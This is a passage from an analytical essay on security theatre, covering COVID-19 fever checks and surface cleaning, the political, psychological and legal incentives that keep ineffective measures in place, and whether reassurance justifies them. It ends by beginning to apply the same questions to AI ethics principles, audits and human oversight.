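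Fever checks did about as poorly during COVID-19 as this suggests. In February 2020 Billy Quilty and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that temperature checks on both departure and arrival would miss 46% of infected travellers. The results in practice were worse. Between January and September 2020 American officials checked about 766,000 arriving passengers for fever and other symptoms, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. They sent 298 for a medical assessment, and nine tested positive. Nobody knows how many of the passengers were infected, but if only one in 1,000 were, the checks found about 1% of those infected.

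Fever checks are better suited to diseases like SARS, which spread in 2003. SARS patients were generally most infectious after their fever began, so a check could in principle stop them in time. The reader who objected to the faulty instrument also claimed that every place that adopted fever screening had kept its SARS outbreak small. Those places were also isolating patients and tracing their contacts, so the screening may have contributed little. Canada carried out about 6.5 million screenings at its airports that year and found no cases of SARS. There were so few infected travellers to find that this is weak evidence either way, like the lack of arrests on the Washington Metro.

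The best figure in favour of airport screening is for dengue, which mosquitoes spread. Another reader of Schneier's post quoted research in which screening found 40 of the 48 imported cases that an active surveillance system identified. The true detection rate was probably lower, because the 48 exclude cases the system missed. Finding a dengue patient at the airport can still be useful, because he is not infecting the other people in the queue and officials have time to keep mosquitoes away from him.

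Fever checks might also deter people with a temperature from travelling if they expect to be put in quarantine. A count of positive tests would not include these people, and no one seems to have measured how often this happens. The claim that fever checks could keep COVID-19 out of a country has been disproven. They may have slowed it a little, but this is unproven. For people who relied on them to keep infected passengers off a plane, the checks were theatre. In June 2021 the Kennedy Center, a performing arts venue in Washington, was still taking visitors' temperatures while acknowledging that the benefit was psychological.

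### Surface cleaning and the date of the verdict

Cleaning surfaces against COVID-19 was better justified at first. In March 2020 nobody knew how much the virus spread through the air and how much through touch. Laboratory researchers reported that month that it could survive for up to three days on plastic and steel. Other infections do spread on hands and door handles, disinfectant was cheap, and waiting for better evidence might have led to many deaths.

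As early as 6 March 2020, Bob Cooney, a consultant to virtual-reality arcades, advised their owners to "practice hygiene theater" for customers. By the purpose definition, cleaning done on his advice was theatre from the start. But customers at these arcades share headsets that they wear on their faces, and wiping them between customers was sensible given what people knew that March.

The phrase "hygiene theatre" became a criticism on 27 July 2020, when the journalist Derek Thompson published *Hygiene Theater Is a Huge Waste of Time* in The Atlantic. He argued that deep cleaning did little against a virus that spread mainly through the air and that it gave people a false sense of security. Earlier that month the microbiologist Emanuel Goldman had pointed out in The Lancet Infectious Diseases that the laboratory experiments started with far more virus than a cough or sneeze leaves on a surface.

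In April 2021 the CDC estimated from models that each contact with a contaminated surface had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an infection. That limit applies to a single touch, so someone who touched contaminated surfaces 20 times a day for a month would have up to a 6% chance of infection, which is not negligible. But most surfaces people touch have no live virus on them, and handwashing removes much of the remaining risk without disinfecting the building.

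It would be harsh to call the surface cleaning theatre from the start, even though the virus didn't change between March 2020 and April 2021 in a way that made surfaces safer. Real protection is a reduction in expected harm, and expected harm depends on the evidence available. In March 2020 the expected benefit of wiping a supermarket trolley was considerable, and a year later it was tiny. The useless stadium search is different, because its designers could have spent an afternoon trying to smuggle something in and discovered the problem.

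Anyone who calls a measure theatre should therefore say what period they mean. Thompson made the charge when his argument was good but few measurements supported it, and a cautious shopkeeper could reasonably have kept wiping counters that summer. More disruptive measures needed justification sooner. New York began closing its subway overnight for cleaning in May 2020 and didn't restore full service until May 2021, leaving night workers without trains for a year. By the last weeks of the closure, the claim that such cleaning gave much protection against COVID-19 had been disproven, so the cleaning had become theatre for passengers who still felt safer because of it. Hospital cleaning never became theatre, because patients are vulnerable to many germs that spread by touch.

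## Why measures that do not protect are adopted and kept

Governments, hospitals and companies can adopt a useless measure and keep it for decades without anyone acting in bad faith. Voters reward protection they can see. Frightened people think about how bad a disaster would be and forget how unlikely it is. Officials expect blame for precautions they leave out, and organisations lose track of what their safety procedures were for. The same pressures also produce measures that work, such as the cockpit doors that airlines reinforced after September 11.

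### What voters can see

Much of the work that prevents terrorism happens out of public view. Schneier cites hiring Arabic translators and arresting plotters without publicity, which he says doesn't help politicians at election time. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), he writes that missile defence is a better campaign issue than intelligence funding.

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models this problem with three players: a government, its voters and a terrorist organisation. The government divides its resources among observable counterterrorism, unobservable counterterrorism, other public services and its own benefit. Each observable measure defends against one tactic, as a checkpoint defends against hijacking, while unobservable measures, such as infiltrating a terrorist group, help against every tactic. The terrorists switch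 away from tactics that the government has defended against. The voters decide whether to re-elect the government, but can reward only what they observe.

A government seeking re-election spends more on observable measures than would be best for security. The problem is worst when the government cares less about terrorism than voters do, or cares a lot about benefiting itself. It also gets worse as terrorists have more tactics to choose from, since each visible measure then blocks a smaller share of them. One remedy is for voters to demand less from the government in other areas, which makes office more attractive and so gives the government a stronger reason to earn re-election.

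Voters in this model have reason to reward visible measures, because doing so gives them more influence over a government that might prefer to spend the money on itself. Each measure makes the tactic it targets harder, but the government buys too many of them. The model explains theatre only if we also assume that voters can see a measure without seeing how well it works. That assumption fits airport checkpoints fairly well, because the results of covert tests there are secret.

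Voters who judge the government by results instead will learn little when attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack is 2% a year, and the government can afford either a hidden measure that cuts it to 1% or a visible one that cuts it to 1.9%. The hidden measure reduces the risk ten times as much, but the chance of four years without an attack is 96.1% with the hidden measure (0.99⁴) and 92.6% with the visible one (0.981⁴). A voter who initially thought the government equally likely to have chosen either measure should, after four years without an attack, be only 51% confident that it chose the hidden one. She would need about 120 years without an attack to become 75% confident.

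She would learn more from an attack, but still not much. If at least one occurred in the four years, she should be about 65% confident that the government had bought the weaker measure. A government that had bought the better one could still easily lose the election, with nothing to show the voters.

Announcing a hidden measure, as Bush did when he promised more air marshals, earns a government less credit than posting a soldier at the gate, because voters can't easily check how many marshals are flying or whether they are any good. The model doesn't show how large this bias is in any real country. Measuring it would require comparing what governments spend with how much protection each kind of spending buys, and much of that information is secret.

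### Fear and small probabilities

When strong emotions are involved, people tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to its probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, distinguishes this from the better-known tendency to think an event more likely because examples come easily to mind. Someone who neglects probability may know that a plane crash is very unlikely and still refuse to fly.

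Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome. For a $20 loss, the median answer was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The shock worried people almost as much when it was very unlikely as when it was nearly certain.

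Sunstein's own experiment is less convincing. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. When the risk was ten times higher, at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the average payment rose by 173% among students who read the plain description and by 81% among those who read the gruesome one. He expected this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

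*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that payments for the vividly described cancer did not vary with the risk. In Sunstein's original figures, the median stayed at $100, but the average did vary. The students had only seven amounts to choose from, so the median could have stayed the same despite a real change in what they were willing to pay.

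Another experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, about attractive outcomes instead of frightening ones, has failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) found a very small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, which tracks replications. This is a reason for caution about the theory behind both experiments, though it doesn't refute the shock experiment.

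There is more evidence that even calm people respond too little to differences between small probabilities. In one study that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. If voters value protection in the same way, they may give a government nearly as much credit for a small reduction in the risk of an attack as for a large one. But most of these studies used imaginary payments, and Sunstein grants that people may do better when they make real purchases.

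A vivid threat can also create demand for a narrow defence. Schneier calls overly specific attack scenarios, such as anthrax spread from crop dusters or terrorist scuba divers, "movie-plot threats". Airports banned small blades because the September 11 hijackers had used them, and American police searched subway passengers after the London bombers attacked underground trains. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes of loss. The second policy also covered terrorism, but the word "terrorism" in the first gave people something to picture.

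The public and experts sometimes disagree for reasons other than neglect of probability. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticises Sunstein's account of public fear from a cultural point of view. Sunstein himself accepts that people may reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, such as whether a death is painful or whether a risk falls mainly on the poor. Such values can justify spending more to prevent a death from terrorism than a death on the road, but they can't justify a measure that prevents neither. A voter who dreads terrorism therefore has more reason to ask whether a security checkpoint works.

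Officials can give frightened people what they ask for without being cynical, because they have the same psychology as everyone else and work for the public. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* attributes excessive precautions by companies and governments partly to their own tendencies and partly to their need to respond to individuals.

### Blame and lawsuits

Someone who leaves out a visible precaution usually takes a greater personal risk than someone who adds a useless one. If nothing happens, few people notice either decision. If something does happen, whoever left out the precaution has to explain why, and others may not accept the event's low probability as a good enough reason.

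Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested how much difference hindsight makes. In an imaginary administrative hearing, one group of participants decided whether a city should take precautions against a flood that might damage a riverside property. Other participants, acting as jurors in a trial after the flood, decided whether the city should have taken them. The precaution was to hire people to tend a bridge over the winter, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). Only 24% of the first group wanted the city to hire them, but 56.9% of the jurors said it should have. The researchers changed the conditions for some jurors to reduce the effect of hindsight, but those jurors were no more lenient.

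It can be reasonable to think worse of a decision after a disaster. A flood, for example, is some evidence that floods are more likely than a city believed. But if the city had good records of past floods, one more should change its estimate only slightly. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes a further error, outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. By law, jurors must judge whether the conduct was reasonable at the time, which is hard to do once they know how it turned out.

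The electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborns show how the risk of a lawsuit can make a useless measure worth buying. Schneier points out that a hospital might correctly argue in court that abductions are too rare to justify the bracelets, but the other side would put a weeping mother on the stand. Suppose a hospital delivers 3,750 babies a year. At the historical rate of one abduction per 375,000 births, it should expect one abduction a century. Suppose also that a jury would award the family $10 million if the hospital had no bracelets and $2 million if it had them. The bracelets would then save the hospital an average of $80,000 a year, even if they never prevented an abduction. At $10 a baby, they would cost $37,500 a year.

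Schneier writes that theatre of this kind "provides real security against the legal threat". It protects the hospital but makes the babies no safer, and the hospital saves money that a family would otherwise have received. The administrator who buys the bracelets is still making a sensible decision with the hospital's money, and she may sincerely believe that they work.

The threat of such a lawsuit can matter even if no case reaches a jury. An obstetrician who replied to Schneier wrote that some hospitals can't get insurance without a bracelet system, or have to pay more for it. Once an insurer requires the bracelets, the administrator has no reason to ask whether they prevent abductions. A father wrote that his daughter's bracelet often fell off and stayed off for long periods without setting off an alarm. Even that bracelet might have helped the hospital in court, as long as the family's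 lawyer didn't know about the failures.

Public officials face similar incentives even without the threat of a lawsuit. Schneier gives the example of officials who turned off mobile phone service in their tunnels because terrorists might use phones to set off bombs. If terrorists then bomb a tunnel in another city, these officials have still done their job. Someone higher up is best placed to weigh all the targets against each other, but Schneier expects the public to judge that person harshly too. After an attack on a chemical plant, "we didn't know the target" would not satisfy people who wanted to know why nobody had protected it.

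### Procedures that outlive their purpose

Organisations can also keep useless measures that voters and jurors have never heard of. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal procedures partly because outsiders expect them to, and that these procedures then drift away from the actual work, which sociologists call decoupling. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often become rituals in which the auditor checks paperwork rather than the work itself.

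A factory might require a supervisor to inspect a ladder and sign a form before anyone climbs it. At first he checks every rung. After two years without a broken ladder, and with a production target to meet, he signs the whole week's forms in advance on Monday morning. An auditor visits, finds every form complete and reports full compliance. She has done her job, which is to check the forms, so she would have noticed a missing form but not a cracked rung. The managers who read her report now feel better protected than they are, though the workers who climb the ladders may know about the missed inspections.

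Audits of paperwork can identify the worst cases, because a factory that can't produce any ladder inspection forms probably doesn't inspect its ladders. They become less informative once everyone has learned to produce the forms.

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. Signing the ladder form, for example, is safety work whether or not it prevents a fall. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may help to prevent injuries, but they stress that organisations often do it for other purposes, which one has to know to understand it.

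A critical blog post, *Smoke Screen Safety*, lists the four types of safety work in their scheme:

- Social: affirming that the organisation values safety.
- Demonstrated: proving to outsiders that the work is safe.
- Administrative: making and following rules.
- Physical: changing the workplace itself.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed that safety professionals concentrate on the first three and find it hard to do physical safety work within their organisations. When their advice conflicts with line managers' aims, those aims come first. The professionals often couldn't say what their tasks were meant to achieve.

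Measures other than physical changes may also prevent injuries. The blog post objects that the four types leave out helping people to tackle risk. For example, a conversation that persuades a worker to tie off his ladder may do more good than a new ladder.

Regulators can make matters worse if they inspect a company's management system without good evidence that a better system means fewer injuries. In Comcare's session with Provan and Rae, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, the host asked what evidence regulators rely on when they do this. An inspector can read a safety plan in an afternoon, but learning how people actually work on a night shift takes much longer. She may choose to read the plan because she has 40 other companies to visit.

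### Which measures get withdrawn

Visibility alone does not explain well why governments keep some measures and drop others. The soldiers in California's airports were about as visible as a measure can be, yet they left after eight months. If only visibility mattered, governments short of money would cut hidden measures first and keep visible ones for as long as voters gave them credit.

Fading fear better explains why these measures are dropped. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. Schneier offered the same explanation in 2005, when the Department of Homeland Security was considering looser rules for air passengers. In his view, shoes and small blades were no less dangerous than before, but people had stopped picturing the attacks. People may also lose patience with a measure sooner if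 it burdens them often. Sunstein cites an unpublished study in which frequent travellers were less willing than others to spend money or wait longer to reduce the risk of an air disaster.

The risk of blame, unlike fear, can explain why passengers were still taking off their shoes more than 23 years after Reid's attempt. An official who abolishes a precaution is held responsible for the next attack of that kind, and gets little thanks if there isn't one. Officials are therefore likely to withdraw measures mainly when they can point to a replacement. For example, other guards replaced the soldiers, and the TSA defended ending the lighter ban by saying that screeners could concentrate on explosives.

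SPOT, the TSA's behaviour-detection programme, seems to have outlived its purpose. If few travellers noticed its officers, public demand can't explain why it lasted so long without good evidence that it worked. The TSA ended it as a separate programme by moving the staff into ordinary screening, and organisations give up a procedure more easily when nobody has to lose a job over it.

These are only a few cases, and more than one explanation fits most of them. An official afraid of blame may keep a rule that the public has stopped caring about, and years later his successors may not know why it exists. Giving every new measure an expiry date would help with rules whose purpose has been forgotten, because somebody would have to justify keeping them. It would help less with fear of blame, since an official who feared being held responsible for the next attack could renew the measure each time.

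## Can reassurance justify a measure that does not protect?

In January 2007 Schneier visited friends in a maternity ward and came away with a partial defence of security theatre. The hospital had put electronic bracelets on the newborns, which set off an alarm if anyone carried a baby through the ward's doors. He thought the bracelets did little about a danger that was already tiny, but that they let mothers relax while doctors took their babies away for tests. His argument needs five premises:

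1. People sometimes fear a risk more than it warrants.
2. Excess fear does harm.
3. A visible measure reduces the fear.
4. It does so more cheaply than information would.
5. It wrongs no one.

If all five hold, a measure can be worth having even though it doesn't protect anyone from the harm it is supposed to prevent. Schneier argues mainly for the first three. He calls the bracelets a low-cost way to calm parents, but he doesn't compare them with telling parents the odds or ask whether parents would mind the pretence.

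### Bracelets and bottle caps

By Schneier's figures, abductors took about 233 newborns in the United States over 22 years. That is between ten and eleven a year out of 4 million births, hence his risk of 1 in 375,000. He gives no price for the bracelets, but if they cost $5 a birth, fitting every newborn would cost $20 million a year. That is about $1.9 million per abduction prevented if the bracelets stopped every one, or $19 million if they stopped one in ten. Abductions had become much rarer by the time he wrote, so the cost of preventing one was probably higher still.

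A cost of $1.9 million is within the range that American regulators accept per life saved, so bracelets that never failed might be worth buying for their protection alone. But two fathers told Schneier that the bracelets had slipped off their babies more than once, though one said the bracelet had still reassured his wife.

Reassurance costs much less than prevention here. If a quarter of mothers would otherwise worry about abduction, and the bracelets calm all of them, the cost is $20 per worried mother. Many parents would pay that for a calmer hospital stay.

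Schneier's other example is the tamper-resistant packaging that appeared on over-the-counter medicines in the 1980s, after someone poisoned bottles of the painkiller Tylenol. A poisoner can inject through the seal with a syringe, or replace the seal well enough to fool an unwary buyer. Schneier therefore considers the packaging largely theatre, but credits it with bringing people's fear closer to the real risk, which was minimal. He may be underrating the seals. Someone who tampers with a bottle in a shop on impulse probably has no syringe, and if he opens the bottle and puts it back, he leaves a broken seal.

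Excess fear can harm people by leading them to choose something more dangerous. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, the columnist Peter Glaskowsky argued in 2008 that theatre has a proper use when frightened people avoid flying although it is safer than the alternatives. Soldiers at an airport who stop no terrorists are still theatre as a defence against terrorism, but they reduce a nervous traveller's risk of dying on the road if they reassure her enough to fly instead of drive. However, a visible measure can also put off more travellers than it calms, as the screening of checked bags seems to have done.

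### Does visible security calm people?

Schneier thought posting soldiers in airports was probably the right way to reassure a jittery public. A reader replied that he would have felt better knowing their guns had no bullets.

Experiments have produced similarly mixed results. *It's not just criminals who feel unsafe when the police are around* (Jarrett, 2013) describes two by Evelien van de Veer and her colleagues. In the first, they asked more than 200 Amsterdam residents who were out shopping how safe they felt at that moment, some with two to four police officers patrolling in view and others with none. The police made no difference overall, but men felt less safe when a patrol was nearby. In the second, the researchers showed 124 students a photograph of a street, with or without a police officer edited into it. The officer made an alley covered in graffiti seem safer and a leafy residential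 street seem less safe.

One explanation is that a police officer is a sign of both danger and protection. In the alley, the students could already see signs of danger, so the officer mostly suggested protection. In the leafy street, he gave them a reason to wonder what was wrong. The Police Foundation's *Armed reassurance* (2016) makes the same point about armed police, who can signal both risk and control.

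*An experimental study of responses to armed police in Great Britain* (Yesberg, Bradford and Dawson, 2021) tested online whether armed police reassure people who have terrorism on their minds. Participants saw pictures of armed and unarmed officers, some after being prompted to think about terrorism. They responded more negatively to the armed officers, and the prompt did not change this. Unexpectedly, the prompt lowered people's trust in the police and their sense that the police were legitimate. British police don't routinely carry guns, so the same pictures might have less effect in a country where police do.

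The best evidence that visible security reassures people comes from Norway, where a terrorist's car bomb killed eight people in Oslo's government district in July 2011. *Security interventions and perceived safety and threat following workplace terrorism* (2020) followed ministry employees, surveying 1,493 of them 10 months after the bombing, 1,289 after 22 months and 1,009 after 34 months. It compared their answers with how many visible security measures, such as roadblocks, guards and bulletproof glass, each ministry had.

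Employees in ministries with more visible security were somewhat more likely to agree that they felt safe at work. In an analysis that left out evacuation training, each extra point on the scale of installed measures was associated with 14% higher odds of a higher safety rating. When the researchers included the training, which also meant dropping ministries with no training records, the link was no longer statistically significant. Visible security had no clear link to how strongly employees expected another attack.

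People usually feel safer as time passes after an attack, and ministries keep adding security over the same period, so the effects of time and security are hard to separate. When the researchers adjusted for time, the link between security and feeling safe became much weaker. Most employees also felt safe already, with an average rating of 4.08 out of 5 at the first survey, so the security could do little to reduce fear.

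A Danish study from 2011 also found that fences, cameras and uniformed guards made people feel safer in crowded places. Dalgaard-Nielsen, Laisen and Wandorf suggest in *Visible Counterterrorism Measures in Urban Spaces* (2016) that this may be because Danes trust one another and their institutions. In schools, by contrast, several studies found that students felt less safe where there was more visible security, according to the Norwegian paper. Most of those studies surveyed students only once, and schools with more violence are more likely to install security, so students may have felt unsafe beforehand.

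Surveys about a controversial measure are even harder to interpret. George Mason University's *New WashPost-Schar School Poll* (2025) covered 604 randomly chosen residents of Washington, D.C., soon after President Donald Trump sent federal agents and National Guard troops to patrol the city. Edwards-Levy's *DC residents feel less safe after Trump takeover* reports that more than half had noticed the extra forces, and that 61% of those felt less safe because of them. Yet the Washington Examiner's *Washington, DC, is not a serious city* points out that the share of all residents who felt "very safe" had risen from 26% in May to 39%.

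Both results may be right. Residents who hadn't noticed the patrols could account for some of the rise, and others may have answered as they did to dispute a president's claim that their city was dangerous. About eight in ten opposed the deployment, and people who dislike a policy are unlikely to tell a pollster that it makes them feel safer. The poll is therefore poor evidence of whether the patrols raised or lowered anyone's fear.

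Visible security seems most likely to reassure people who already think they are in danger and who trust whoever provides it. That partly supports Schneier, since his argument is about frightened people. But officials can't show soldiers only to frightened passengers, and seeing soldiers may make the others start to worry. None of these studies tested measures known to be useless, and roadblocks and bulletproof glass may well protect a ministry from the next bomb. If working measures reassure people as well as useless ones do, an official who wants to calm the public should look for a visible measure that works before settling for theatre.

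### Would the truth work as well?

Another of Schneier's readers suggested comparing the cost of theatre with the cost of education, since both can correct an exaggerated fear. He thought the bracelets were a rare case where theatre is the better choice, because teaching mothers about the real risk would be tedious and probably pointless. He had a point, since a mother who has just given birth may accept that the odds are 1 in 375,000 and still be afraid. But a nurse could also reassure her without a bracelet, by telling her who is taking the baby and why, and by letting her come along to the test.

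Some evidence suggests that information can reduce fear of terrorism. The Norwegian paper cites a study in which telling people how to prepare for an attack lowered their estimate of their own risk. It also cites research, based on interviews with experts, which warned that counterterrorism efforts may make the public more afraid. In the ministries, evacuation training had no detectable effect on how safe employees felt, though it might save their lives in another attack.

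By 2009 Schneier preferred "direct appeals to our feelings" to theatre. He thought leaders could best help people feel secure by acting secure around them, and he praised Londoners for riding trains and buses the day after the bombings of July 2005. Acting secure costs less than posting soldiers and doesn't involve pretending that a useless measure works. But many Londoners had to get to work, so the full trains don't show how they felt. And if the danger is real, a leader's calm can mislead people as badly as a useless checkpoint.

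Reassurance doesn't always depend on deception. Doctors have long given placebos, treatments with no active ingredient, to patients who believed they were real medicine. Boozang (2002), a legal scholar, argues in *The Therapeutic Placebo* that this deception should be allowed. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and his colleagues tested placebos without deceiving patients. They randomly divided 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome into two groups and gave one group pills openly described as placebos, explaining that placebos can help. After three weeks, 59% of that group reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the group who got no pills. The patients knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

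Open placebos, which patients know are inert, are a promising treatment for discomfort but a poor model for airport security. A patient wants to feel better, so he gets what he wants if the pill makes him feel better. A passenger wants to avoid being blown up, and soldiers at the airport make him feel safer because he believes they make an attack less likely. If the airport told him they didn't, most of the comfort would probably disappear.

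Glaskowsky tells a story that suggests people can still take some comfort in a measure after learning that it does not protect them. At a conference in 2008, Schneier was explaining how the Tylenol poisonings had led to tamper-evident packaging when he broke the seal on a bottle of water. He hadn't noticed the connection until Glaskowsky pointed it out. But Schneier also knew that almost nobody poisons bottled water, so he may have been relying on that rather than on the cap.

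Persad grants that health theatre makes patients feel respected and secure, but the feeling of security depends more on a false belief. A patient can feel respected because her doctor listened, examined her and explained why a scan wouldn't help. A scan makes her feel secure only if she thinks it protects her. An honest doctor can therefore preserve most of the feeling of respect but much less of the feeling of security.

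Even Glaskowsky, who welcomed Schneier's defence of security theatre, called such theatre "still a kind of fraud". A commenter on Udell's *A new appreciation of security theater* objected that people had said the caps would prevent poisonings, not that they would make anyone feel safer. Reassurance can sometimes be offered honestly. A father told Schneier that at one hospital the mother's tag made a pleasant noise when her baby came near and an unpleasant one when somebody else's did. The staff explained that this was in case they brought her the wrong baby. The tag reassured his wife and guarded against a mistake that hospitals can make, and the staff didn't need to exaggerate the threat from kidnappers.

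A measure can wrong people without deceiving them. In *Temperature Screening and Civil Liberties During an Epidemic*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2020) points out that fever checks can keep someone with a harmless fever from buying food or taking the metro to work. The harm falls on the person turned away, not on the customers who feel safer inside the shop. By contrast, a baby loses nothing by wearing a bracelet.

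### Money, carelessness and trust

Theatre can also take resources from measures that work. Schneier made this objection in 2009, and the ACLU of Massachusetts applies it to bag searches on a subway that urgently needs repairs and staff. Money spent on bracelets for newborns could likewise go toward preventing infant deaths. When Schneier wrote, about one American baby in 145 died in infancy, or roughly 27,600 a year. If hospitals could save one baby for every $5 million, the $20 million for bracelets would save four a year.

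Buying the bracelets sacrifices those four babies' lives only if hospitals would otherwise have spent the money on saving them, rather than on something like a new lobby. The objection is stronger for a fixed security budget, because a police officer who is searching bags can't spend that time on an investigation.

People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. Stanley warned that fever checks could lull people into "complacent sloppiness" about keeping their distance. The security analyst Scott Stewart (2014) made a similar claim about office buildings, where he had often seen staff defeat expensive access controls by propping doors open with rubbish bins. Neither tested whether the measures made people more careless. Staff may prop a door open because carrying boxes through it is a nuisance, whether or not there is a camera above it.

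The evidence from car safety is better, but mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws and found that they saved lives, and found no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless.

Even slight risk compensation matters more for theatre than for a measure that works. Suppose that feeling protected makes people careless enough to raise their risk by 10%. If the measure itself halves the risk, they end up with 55% of the original risk (0.5 × 1.1). If it does nothing, they end up with 110%, so the reassurance has made them less safe. This is a bigger concern with an infectious disease, where people can protect themselves by changing their behaviour, than with a hijacking, where passengers can do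 little to protect themselves.

People may also stop trusting officials once they find out that a measure does not protect them. In *Harms of Post-9/11 Airline Security*, Schneier names lost trust as the first of the wider harms of airport security, because passengers suspect that officials are protecting their own careers. The ACLU wrote ten years after September 11 that American policy had undermined the trust of communities whose help mattered against terrorism. This applies less directly to theatre, because the ACLU was writing about torture, surveillance and discrimination, which could destroy trust even if they worked perfectly.

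Exposure plausibly does some damage. Parents who discover that a bracelet was only for show have a reason to doubt the same hospital when it tells them that a vaccine is safe. But nobody has shown that trust "collapses". The 2015 leak of the TSA's covert test results was about as complete an exposure as a security agency could suffer, and Americans kept flying. They had few good alternatives over long distances, so this doesn't show whether they still trusted the screeners. Finding out would require asking the same people before and after such a leak whether they believed the agency about other things.

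### Fear above, equal to and below the risk

Suppose, with invented figures, that a traveller's real risk is 4 in a million and that a useless but impressive measure halves the risk she thinks she faces.

| Her fear at the start | Real risk | Felt risk before | Felt risk after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the risk | 4 | 10 | 5 | 6 too high | 1 too high |
| Equal to the risk | 4 | 4 | 2 | None | 2 too low |
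| Below the risk | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 too low | 3 too low |

Schneier's argument holds only when a traveller's fear exceeds the risk, because reassurance then brings her belief closer to the truth. If her fear was accurate, reassurance makes her overconfident. If she was already overconfident, like the *Titanic*'s passengers, it makes her more so, and she may not seek safety when she needs to.

An accurate fear can be miserable too, and relieving it can be kind, but that does not require a false claim of protection. A patient waiting for biopsy results may be right to be afraid, and nothing he does in the meantime will change them. A friend can comfort him by sitting with him. If the friend instead told him that a useless treatment would protect him, he might believe it and turn down a treatment that could help.

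Even when fear starts above the risk, a measure can reduce it too far. A parent who stops worrying about abductions loses little because the risk is so small, but a diner who stops worrying about COVID-19 because a waiter took her temperature could infect her grandmother. Glaskowsky also reports a warning from a member of Schneier's audience that people will keep the good feelings if the danger later grows. If the traveller's real risk rises from 4 to 8 in a million while she still believes it is 5, reassurance that was nearly accurate becomes misleading, even though the measure has not changed.

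Officials who want to use the argument therefore need good evidence that the public is overestimating the risk. For newborns, they had 22 years of data on abductions. When the soldiers arrived in American airports in the autumn of 2001, nobody knew whether the hijackers had accomplices preparing another attack. Schneier wrote in 2007 that travellers had been safer than they felt, but in the first week an official could only have guessed that.

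## AI ethics measures: principles, boards, audits and human oversight

Companies and governments that use artificial intelligence (AI) also try to reassure people by publishing ethical principles, setting up boards, commissioning audits and promising that a human will check the software's decisions. Critics who think these measures are for show often call them ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing (making a business look kinder to the environment than it is). Ethics washing usually means using the appearance of ethical care to deflect criticism or regulation.

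That sense of ethics washing implies a motive, whereas the effect definition judges whether a measure is theatre by what it does, so either can occur without the other. If a company sets up an ethics board to keep regulators away, and the board happens to stop a dangerous product, the company is ethics washing but the board isn't theatre. If another company's founders sincerely believe in their board, but it makes customers feel safer while the engineers ignore its advice, the board is theatre without any ethics washing.

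Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, found that some definitions of ethics washing are based on intentions, some on behaviour and some on both. They chose behaviour because outsiders can observe it, and define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting accordingly. By this definition, the sincere founders would also be ethics washing if they had advertised their board. Ethics washing still differs from theatre, because a company can make empty promises that reassure nobody.

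### Measures that work by changing decisions

Unlike a lock, a document or committee protects people only if it changes someone's decision in a way that reduces harm. An engineer might read her company's principles, agree with them and build the same product she would have built without them.

Such measures often reassure people other than those at risk. An employer may buy hiring software because the seller mentions an audit, while the applicants the software rejects don't know it exists.

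Published information can also reassure people because it omits what might worry them. Amsterdam and Helsinki keep public registers of algorithms their city governments use. Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* (2024) describes research by Corinne Cath and a co-author that compares these registers with security theatre, partly because the entries mostly cover uncontroversial uses. Residents who find nothing alarming in such a register learn little about the systems it omits.

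The four questions to ask of a security measure also apply here:

| Measure | Which harm? | By what path? | What would show failure? | Who feels safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics office | Harmful products | It stops or changes them | Products come out the same as without it | Customers, regulators |
| Bias audit | Discrimination in hiring | Employers fix or drop biased tools | Biased tools stay in use | Employers, voters |
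| Human reviewer | Wrong automated decisions | The reviewer corrects them | As many wrong decisions as before | Officials, the public |
| Chatbot safeguard | Dependence, self-harm | Users take a break or get help | As much harm among users who have it | Users, parents |

### Principles and ethics offices

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi cites a count of 84 documents containing AI ethics principles by 2019, and research showing that the most common principles are the most abstract. Almost anyone can endorse "fairness", since a developer can't tell from the word alone which product to cancel.

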